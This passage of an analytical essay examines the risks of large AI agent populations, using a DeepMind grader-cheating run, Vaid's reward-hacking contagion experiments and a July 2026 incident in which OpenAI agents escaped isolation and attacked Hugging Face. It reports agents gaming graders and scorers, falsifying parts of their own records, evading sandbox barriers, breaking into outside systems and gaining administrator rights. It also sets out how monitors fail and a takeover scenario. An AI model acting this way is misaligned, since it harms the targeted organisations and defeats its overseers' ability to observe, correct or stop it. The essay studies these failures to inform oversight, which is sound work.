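One agent that switched to cheating wrote that the threat of no credit "now appears to be a bluff", because the grader was accepting other agents' false proofs. Others gave up on honest work after cheats repeatedly took the problems they were working on, according to Clark in *Import AI 472*. Bariach and Law illustrate the same pressure with 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. If ninety turn back and the other ten come home with the catch, fewer boats are likely to turn back next time.

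One whistleblower inspected the library, warned three other agents and stopped working in protest. Another confirmed the flaw without using it, posted a public warning, filed a report and left. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed repairs to the grader.

The complaints changed nothing because nobody read them during the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw, 24 refused to use it, but the other 14 were enough to take every remaining problem.

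The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, and tbreak reports that the split into cheats, converts and whistleblowers did too. Neither outlet gives the number of runs or the percentages for the other runs. The published percentages therefore describe one run and cannot be used to estimate how often agents cheat or object.

The case study shows that copies of one model with the same instructions can divide over a rule, and that a minority can defeat the purpose of a project in under half an hour. We can't tell from it which feature of the set-up was responsible. The grader was weak, every prize rewarded speed and nobody enforced the rule, and changing just one of these might have led to a different result.

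### More activity than people can read

Davenport's limit of perhaps fewer than ten agents applies to supervisors who try to follow everything, but supervisors can instead read the logs of a random sample of agents. In the DeepMind run, 14 agents had cheated by the end, and someone who then read the complete logs of 20 randomly chosen agents would have had a 97% chance of including at least one of them. When only the first agent had cheated, the chance would have been 20%. Sampling therefore works well for detecting behaviour that is already common, but much less well for detecting the first agent that discovers it.

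Supervisors can also watch a few results that would look odd if something were wrong. By the end of the run, the grader's list of solved problems included conjectures that mathematicians had failed to resolve. Anyone watching that list would have had good reason to read one of the proofs.

Finding out exactly what happened takes more work. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, its investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. They judged that reading them by hand would be "completely infeasible" in the time they had, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered these agents often unreliable. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have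 detected any.

AI monitors can therefore read what people can't, but people then need a way to check the monitors. One possible check is to hide known examples of cheating in the logs and count how many the monitor finds. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a review that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in August 2026, Anderson recommends running the monitor on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from a different family. Copies of the same model may go wrong in the same circumstances.

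### Faster than people can respond

The DeepMind agents solved a problem honestly about every 92 seconds, then falsely "solved" one about every 48 seconds. A supervisor who checked every half hour could have missed the entire episode.

A control can work without waiting for a person, though. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too far, and the organisers could similarly have set the grader to pause if it accepted more than ten proofs in ten minutes. The false proofs arrived at 12 or 13 every ten minutes, while the honest ones averaged six or seven. This limit might also have interrupted honest work, since agents probably solved the easiest problems in a burst at the start. The designer of such a control must know in advance what to measure and set a limit that people won't soon switch off because of false alarms.

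Speed also matters less when people can undo the result. The organisers could strike out 34 false proofs the next day, but nobody can recover secrets that agents have stolen from another company's computers. Anderson notes that an attacker with many agents working in parallel can do more before the defenders respond.

Sometimes people respond slowly mainly because they are slow to notice the problem. Clark reports that when OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to exchange answers, their activity fell sharply a day after the company found out, probably because it intervened.

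### How one discovery becomes common property

In the DeepMind run, several things encouraged cheating at once. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) separated some of them in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could still submit correct code or report the test.

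Vaid found that 7% of agents running on a small OpenAI model cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Agents copied the same cheat less often when it was marked as rejected. But even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated.

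To test how far one agent's cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, one agent cheated in every round, and nothing was marked as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating can therefore spread among agents that would rarely have started it, as expected from the threshold for spreading errors when enough other agents see each cheat.

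The best objection is that agents don't have to copy what they see. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating in the networks also stopped when the opportunity ended, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. How far a discovery spreads depends on the model, which operators choose. This protects people less on the open internet, where an operator who chooses a reliable model can't control which models others run.

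Agents can also influence each other not to cheat. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, the number of cheats fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite them. Corrections may therefore spread better if they come early, before agents see apparent proof that cheating works.

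### Replaceable agents and lasting records

A false proof in the DeepMind library remained available whether or not the agent that wrote it was still running. The agent that discovered the flaw also saved notes about it in its own memory for future runs. Stopping that agent would not have removed the proofs or the notes.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents in the July attack worked together as a tribe rather than a swarm. In a swarm, each member follows its neighbours, and a few compromised members can lead the rest astray. Members of a tribe also share norms, make sacrifices for the group and pass on what they know. Morris thinks the agents had begun to do all of this, through steps that took humans far longer. The comparison explains why stopping individual agents may achieve little. However, a few days of similar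 behaviour is weak evidence that agents will build institutions as durable as people's.

A lasting record also lets people make repairs in one place. Correcting one library is easier than correcting 100 agents, as long as people control the library and know what to remove. Vaid's results suggest that they should remove a cheat rather than label it, because adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

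Replacing agents can work if the successor inherits a summary, but not if it can open a folder of working cheats. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, even though the new problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first problem also had an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%, not much above 32%.

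### What tests of single agents miss

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, so they can't detect failures that arise between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, as Anthropic's research agents did when they duplicated one another's work. Agents with different goals can come into conflict, as the agents rewriting a program did when they sabotaged one another. Agents that should compete can collude, as the sellers did when they matched one another's prices.

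A group also doesn't necessarily have the good properties of its members. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does. For example, every agent might obey an order to stop but first hand its unfinished task to another agent. Each would pass a test of whether it stops when told to, but the work would continue until someone stopped them all at once.

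People can exploit the same gap deliberately. In 2025 a hacking group called GTG-1002 used Claude agents to carry out a spying campaign. The group divided the campaign into small tasks that looked harmless, so a monitor that judged each task separately had little reason to flag them.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) says that nobody can predict the behaviour of a group of agents from safety tests of single agents. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, also describes failures that cannot be reduced to the behaviour of individual agents.

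One of Vaid's experiments suggests that this is too strong. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced most of the difference from lone agents to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after Vaid removed it from their instructions. A test of a single agent could therefore have revealed the problem if it had included that sentence. For this reason, Vaid recommends that developers test models while letting them see other agents' graded work.

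Developers can do this for situations they anticipate. But a large group running for weeks will create records and messages that no tester thought to include, and as Anderson points out, testing one agent can't show how a group will develop. Developers would need to test whole groups, and even those tests may miss what happens when the group is ten times larger or meets agents from another company.

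### Whether to restrict communication

Keeping agents apart might not stop them from spreading cheating, because OpenAI's agents have communicated through places nobody intended for communication, including the German wiki and, before the Hugging Face attack, a store of software packages. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated across separate test runs, using public code repositories.

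Engineers can close the gaps in containment that each case involved, but it is hard to remove every channel between agents that do useful work. Such agents usually need a network, a code repository or a common database, and any of these can carry a message. Complete separation, where agents share no place that one can write to and another can read, is realistic for a test or a narrow task, but much less so for agents that maintain a company's software.

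Paglieri and colleagues draw a different conclusion from their experiment, arguing in a passage quoted by The Indian Express that denying agents legitimate channels only encourages them to set up unmonitored ones. They say developers should therefore provide attractive channels that people can audit. The library that spread the false proofs also let other agents discover them, and the message board let whistleblowers warn the rest. Paglieri and colleagues call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity", meaning that the agents were willing to enforce the rule but lacked the tools.

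This is a good answer to the claim that communication among agents must make oversight harder, but a weaker argument against restricting communication. The Next Web concludes that cutting the agents off would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the audit. That may be true of the first cheat, but without the library every other agent would have had to find the flaw for itself. The reports don't describe a run without the shared channels, so they can't settle the matter. The agents already had approved ways to communicate, so the experiment also couldn't test whether agents without them would have built their own, or whether monitored channels would keep agents from using hidden ones.

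A visible channel helps people only if someone reads it and can act on it. The whistleblowers' reports were clear, and some explained how to fix the grader, but the organisers did not read them until after the run. One person on duty with the power to pause the grader might have changed the result more than any restriction on messages.

Operators could also leave a channel for warnings open but hold back accepted work until it passes a stronger check. In the DeepMind run, most of the damage came through the library because it published each accepted proof at once, while the board carried warnings. Vaid's experiments support this compromise, since agents rarely cheated when they saw only honest work, and warnings were most effective before a cheat had been accepted. A warning in the team's chat sharply reduced copying, but one placed above an honest agent's code in the record had almost no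 effect.

### What to do about large populations

Davenport, who would outlaw large swarms, agrees with Paglieri and colleagues that ease of monitoring matters most in governing a shared resource. But Paglieri and colleagues expect agents to do much of the monitoring, while Davenport insists on human monitors. The DeepMind run partly supports both views. Agents noticed the fraud while it was happening and people did not, but 62 of the 100 agents missed it too. Because all of the agents ran on the same model, they might all have missed a subtler form of cheating.

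A ban would be simple to state and would remove the largest groups from companies that obeyed it, but it would also rule out useful groups. Davenport himself credits about 10,000 OpenAI agents with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. A limit on each owner also would not prevent populations from forming, because a thousand companies with nine agents each could still have 9,000 agents meeting in the same online market.

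Bariach and Law compare that mixed population to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live without a common authority to enforce rules. Well-behaved agents may lose out to others that ignore warnings, so Bariach and Law want as much effort to go into the incentives and conditions that agents share as into the agents' own values. A market with bad incentives could corrupt even a population small enough to fall within Davenport's limit on how many agents one supervisor can follow.

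In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear as a network of narrower agents that hire one another for their skills. There might be no clear moment when it arrives, because no single agent would have changed. They suggest watching for networks that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone. They also think central oversight may be impossible, partly because so many agents contribute to each result that it is hard to tell which of them is responsible.

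Tomašev and colleagues propose having agents trade in controlled markets, with rules and incentives that reward safe behaviour. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explains that such a market could be sealed off from the human economy or open to it, and suggests that high-risk industries may need to test agents in a sealed market first. Tomašev and colleagues also propose safeguards for individual agents, monitoring and regulation, so that one layer can catch problems that another misses. They acknowledge that this works only if the layers fail for largely different reasons, a condition that also applies to voting among agents.

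They also want people to verify agents' actions before those actions affect the outside world, but human attention is again a limit. If 1,000 agents each proposed one such action an hour and a person needed five minutes to check each one, the market would need more than 80 reviewers working at once. Fewer would be enough only if agents proposed such actions less often or a program approved the routine ones.

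In early 2025, when large groups of advanced agents were still rare, Hammond and colleagues called for testing groups of agents, developing secure ways for agents to deal with one another, and learning from fields such as financial regulation. They also warned that giving every agent the right values would not be enough. Two agents that faithfully serve their owners can still work against each other if the owners' interests conflict, and using a better model or fewer agents would not remove that cause.

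## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face. The incident tests both the argument from disorder and the argument from scale, because the agents made serious mistakes but still carried out a large joint operation. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack had ended.

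Most of the evidence about the agents' behaviour comes from METR. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. When they report that an agent believed something, they are basing that on its written reasoning.

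### How the attack unfolded

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off safeguards that normally block such work. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. The tasks came from a collection called ExploitGym. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

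The agents got around the barriers that were supposed to isolate them and tried to deceive the program that would score their work. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used a message board to ask other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of about ten a minute.

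*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the order of events from a talk OpenAI gave in August. Together with METR's findings and OpenAI's technical report, the timeline shows how long it took OpenAI to learn what the agents had done.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Took control of software that many test runs shared, and exchanged messages through it | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
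| 4–7 July | Overloaded the software | OpenAI investigated, wiped the messages, tightened security and restarted the tests |
| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, divided up the work and found Hugging Face credentials exposed online | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI did not notice |
| 12 July | Mostly stopped running, at about 01:30 | METR does not know why they stopped |
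| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 July | Were still attacking OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it |
| 19 July | Were still attacking OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face and began to contain it |

The attack grew quickly. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers return private data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted its version, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's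 datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

### How the agents organised themselves

About ten hours after the board opened, an agent arrived that had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger remaining computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects, and the new agent took over as the main coordinator, although nobody had put any of these agents in charge.

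The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. METR chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The true share among all the agents could plausibly be between 17% and 48%. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other agents took the lead in the attack on Hugging Face.

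The agents also made rules for things they shared. An agent could write HOLD to ask others to wait or VETO to block a proposal. Some files had an owner, and only that owner could change them. One such file disappeared, and its owner did not answer messages. A teammate that had kept a copy checked how the group had dealt with an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The compounding-error formula leaves out this kind of recovery.

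Some conventions caught on only at the second attempt. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave messages for it, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first, and told other agents how to use it. Later that day another agent saw a mailbox within minutes of its creation and copied the design. METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July. A useful idea can therefore die out by chance and still spread later, because with so many agents, another one is likely to think of it again.

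Agents also took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for experiments. One agent reasoned that it should "obey collective", then tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent told it that its chances were already spoiled, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The first agent eventually decided to go ahead.

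In an earlier case, an agent volunteered to try something that might crash it permanently, and it never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. An agent working alone could not have learned from such a test, because it would have crashed. METR concluded that the group probably achieved several things that a single agent of similar ability could not have, even in a much longer run.

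### The mistake behind the attack

Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. They avoided relying on these flags because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. The belief had some basis, since their instructions said they would fail for taking another approach, and they had read about such a check in a paper on ExploitGym. But as METR understands it, OpenAI never implemented the check, and the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

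The group instead spent several days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. Agents that had seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", and some warned newcomers not to look at theirs. Their belief in this check also gave the agents their main motive for the attack, which was to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. METR had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most of the agents would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face if they had known the truth about the scorer.

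Nearly all the agents ran on the same model, and many relied on the same paper, so this looks like a correlated error that comparing opinions would not expose. An experiment could have exposed it, but agents stopped running soon after they submitted their answers, so they could not tell the others their scores. Some volunteers found ways to send back fragments of information about the scoring after they had finished, but these were not enough to correct the belief.

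The group was better at correcting mistakes that events could contradict. For example, the agents' environments sometimes restarted without warning, and the agents tried to work out why. They first blamed a lack of memory, but dropped this theory when other agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. One agent then predicted the time of the next wave of restarts and urged a team to prepare for it. When the prediction failed, other agents quickly pointed this out, but a later agent made another wrong prediction and persuaded several others to hurry their plans.

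In other cases the agents' rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Another discovered that someone had changed its team's files despite its HOLD, so that a job it was about to run would do the wrong thing. The main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents were supposed to break into, but METR could not find out whether it had good reason to think so. The coordinator lost interest in the attack when the agents it had sent to look found no connection.

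By 13 July the group had not found a general way to deceive the scorer. METR cannot say how much of the coordination helped the agents towards that goal and how much distracted them. So the argument from disorder is right that errors can ruin a large group's main project, but here they did not prevent harm to others. Breaking into Hugging Face was a smaller task, and the agents succeeded because they could see at once what worked, whether or not they had a sound reason for attempting it.

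### Whether people could observe, correct or stop the agents

OpenAI failed to recognize the agents' cooperation while it was happening, although its staff had several chances. One internal team noticed agents using a message board in late May. The people who responded to the 27 June alert also saw agents exchanging messages through shared software. According to the company's technical report, when OpenAI investigated the overload in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

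When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI was affected, according to Willison. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI then realized that the two incidents were the same.

The agents' activity was much easier to observe afterwards, because they had left their messages and reasoning in writing. METR traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them. However, in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made parts of its own record misleading. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' written reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but METR might have missed more careful falsification.

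In early July, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages, fixed the weaknesses it had found and removed a password-like credential that many of the agents shared. Tests resumed on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours agents were exchanging messages again by a different route. Deleting the messages could not remove anything the models had learned in training. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained during a period when an earlier unintended message board was available, so it may have learned to look for one. Nobody tried to correct the agents during the attack, because nobody who could have done so knew about it. The incident therefore gives no evidence on whether they would have accepted correction from a person.

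The evidence on stopping the agents is mixed. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's AI analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably shut the agents down, since they had not been discussing any shared deadline. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so it cannot have shut them down in response.

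The agents' organisation did not protect them from such a shutdown, because they all ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. Some of the work continued without the agents that had stopped, as one would expect from the argument from scale. Another agent was coordinating work on 13 July, and a later group found the board and adopted its method of signing messages to prevent impersonation. But activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face cut off access. One of the remaining agents mistook the lock-out for an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover.

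The attacks on OpenAI's own systems are more worrying in this respect. They continued until 19 July, and by then agents had gained administrator rights over a group of computers that ran test environments. An administrator can usually decide which programs keep running, so an agent with these rights might be able to interfere with a shutdown. OpenAI still began containing the activity on 20 July and later deactivated the research model.

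The population was therefore uncontrollable for about 11 days, in the sense that OpenAI could not reliably observe it. The company could probably have stopped the agents at any time during those days if it had known it needed to. On 27 June it knew enough to consider stopping an earlier test, but its staff judged this unnecessary.

The incident also ended too soon to show whether the agents' mistakes would have broken up the group if it had lasted for months. Most of the group had been running for only about three days after the main board opened when an unknown cause removed it.

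### How reliable the investigation is

METR revised its account considerably as it received more data. On its first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators received a nearly complete set for their third visit, and only then discovered that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their records. The investigation did not cover what the agents did after 13 July.

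Even the complete set included only agents that had used the board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts do not show how the rest behaved. The fact that 700 of the 1,200 board users attacked therefore does not show that more than half of such agents would attack a company if they had the chance.

The AI analysts that did much of METR's reading made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were studying. When an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, the analyst describing it failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

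METR warns that this bias may have made the agents' cooperation look more impressive than it was. This matters most for the evidence about motives and coordinators, which depends on AI systems' reading of very long transcripts. The findings about the number of messages and the damage to Hugging Face depend much less on such judgments.

OpenAI could also remove confidential material from METR's report and comment on drafts. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

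### The earlier wiki incident

Like the July agents, agents in a separate incident built a message board without permission. Starting around mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on a German wiki for programmers. They used the wiki to ask for answers, pool their results and share ways around their restrictions. Clark quotes the researchers who found the posts as saying that the agents were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the posts appeared over six weeks under 3,700 names, though one agent could have used several names.

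OpenAI did not disclose the incident at the time. According to Reuters, outside researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, and Cormac Slade Byrd found the posts in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. OpenAI told Reuters that the incident was unrelated to Hugging Face. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, and that the researchers thought these agents were also a different group from the July attackers.

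These cases make it less likely that the July board was a freak event. They are much weaker evidence on whether agents can run a large project, since the wiki agents mainly exchanged answers and tips. The wiki agents' activity dropped once OpenAI found out about it, which suggests that such agents are harder to notice than to stop.

### Warning or negligence

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, considers the incident far more serious than any earlier public case of AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. Six months earlier, the typical case was a single agent altering a test so that its work would pass. Cotra wrote that, compared with those cases, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that by early 2027 agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running secretly inside an AI company.

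In the next steps of Cotra's argument, the hidden agents could bring newer and more capable models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them. The company would meanwhile hand more of its work to the same models, until the group controlled the development of future AI. If governments and armed forces depended on those AI systems by then, the group could seize power. Cotra's date of early 2027 applies only to the first step.

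"More than half of the way" is an impression that can't be checked against any scale. The later steps also require the agents to keep a secret for a long time. The July agents hardly tried to do this, and wrote their plans on a board that OpenAI could have read. Cotra replies that they were trying to fool an automated scorer and might have hidden their work from people if they had seen a reason to.

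Secrecy would also be difficult because agents in hiding would get little feedback on whether people had noticed them. The July agents were in a similar situation and failed to correct their false belief about the scorer. This is some reason to doubt that a hidden group would judge its own safety correctly, though an overly cautious one might still stay hidden.

Other experts think careless engineering explains most of what happened. Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, as saying that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do". He called the security of the test environments extremely lax and said the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier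 Risk Council, called the attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue.

There is good evidence for much of this. OpenAI let agents that were supposed to be isolated use the same software and credentials, and continued to do so after the alert in June. One of its researchers told METR that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some circumstances, although METR did not investigate whether this caused the behaviour. The agents also do not seem to have been trying to do damage for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

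Misra's claim that the agents did exactly what they were trained to do is harder to accept as it stands. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and the agents often recognised this. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond what it had been asked to do, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They could show restraint, as when one agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But METR found only three to six cases in which an agent even considered alerting a human, and none did so. In Google DeepMind's experiment with mathematics agents, by contrast, 24 of 100 tried to stop the cheating, though those agents had an official way to complain.

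Training may have rewarded persistence and cooperation in general without anyone intending this result. In that case Misra is right about the cause, and Cotra may still be right about the danger, because the same training could produce the same behaviour in more capable agents. Better security would have prevented this attack, but that is reassuring only to the extent that companies can be expected to keep their test environments secure as their models get better at breaking out of them.

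The experts also disagree about whether agents could move beyond their developer's reach. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working on the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that an AI system might find a way to run on rented computers, where its developer could not switch it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considers this completely unrealistic for now, because today's most capable models need huge data centres that few organisations have. The July agents ran commands on outside computers, but METR does not report that they copied their own model to one. Thickstun's objection is strong against Aguirre's scenario but weaker against Cotra's, in which the agents stay inside a company that already owns the data centres.

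## Whether unreliable agents are therefore controllable

Making many mistakes does not by itself make agents controllable. People control agents by noticing what they do and intervening, and mistakes help with this only if people see them and respond in time. Those who rely on the argument from disorder often miss this because they treat three claims as one:

1. Errors prevent agents from carrying out a long, coherent plan.
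2. Errors prevent agents from doing serious harm.
3. Errors let people observe, correct and stop the agents.

None of these claims implies the next. An agent that loses track of a month-long project can still delete the only copy of a company's records with one command. An agent too error-prone to do serious harm might still be running on a computer that its owner cannot reach. Reliable agents can also be easy to control. The agents that solved the 20-disk puzzle by voting made no errors as a group, and the central program that passed each move to the next agents could have halted them at any point.

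### What repeated attempts can achieve

Suppose a plan has 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. Its chance of completing the plan without a mistake is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If it noticed each mistake immediately and restarted from the beginning, it would need about 240 steps on average to finish.

Suppose agents save each finished step where others can find it, as Carlini's agents did in their code repository. If a step fails, they can then retry it without restarting the whole run. Each step takes 1/0.95, or about 1.05, tries on average, so the whole plan takes about 53 tries, even though the agents are no more reliable than before. Saving work has much the same effect as being able to recover from mistakes, except that one agent can fix another's.

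Having many agents helps even more when only one has to succeed. If each of 700 agents independently has a 1% chance of finding a way into a computer system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, which is over 99.9%. On average 693 of them fail, so judging the group by its typical member would badly underestimate what the group can do. If the successful agents share their method, the others don't need to find it themselves.

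The same calculation applies to rare misbehaviour. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol respond to real coding tasks from the company's staff to estimate how often it would do something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. This happened in about one task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At that rate, 1,000 independent tasks would have a 92% chance of including at least one such action. OpenAI's examples include making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, so the rate does not measure catastrophic harm.

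### What weakens the arithmetic

The 99.9% figure depends on the agents failing independently. Suppose instead that half of all systems have no flaw these agents could find, and that each agent has a 2% chance of getting into each of the other systems. An agent's average chance is still 1%, but 700 agents get into only about half of the systems, and adding more agents barely changes this. If the agents always succeeded or failed together, 700 of them would have the same 1% chance as one.

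Failed attempts can also give the group away. Suppose the agents try one at a time, each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure leads the defenders to shut out the whole group with probability d. If the agents can otherwise keep trying, the chance that one gets in first is

s / (s + (1 − s)d)

With s at 1%, the result depends heavily on the defenders:

| Chance that a failure gets the group shut out | Chance that the group gets in first |
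|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

Errors help defenders here, because an agent that needs many attempts gives them many chances to notice it. But noticing it helps only if they respond. If staff dismiss an alert, as OpenAI's staff did in June, d stays close to zero. The benefit also shrinks if hundreds of agents try at the same moment, since one may succeed before anyone can respond to the failures.

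Some steps allow only one try, such as persuading a suspicious employee to reveal a password. If five of the 50 steps in the plan are like this, saving finished work raises the chance of success only to 77% (0.95⁵). Agents must also recognise their failures. If they mistake one in five failed steps for successes, they save faulty work for others to build on, and the chance that all 50 steps are correct falls to 59%.

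Errors therefore protect people much better against a plan to stay hidden for months than against a search for a flaw in a program, because many steps in the plan allow only one try, while the search usually allows many.

### Accidents and wrong goals

Errors might also change the kind of harm that agents do. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that many fears about advanced AI depend on it being "supercoherent", or pursuing a single goal with great consistency. His "hot mess" theory is that more intelligent systems may behave less consistently. People, for example, are the most intelligent animals, yet they often undermine themselves and change their minds.

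Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the idea by running models on the same questions many times. They split each model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

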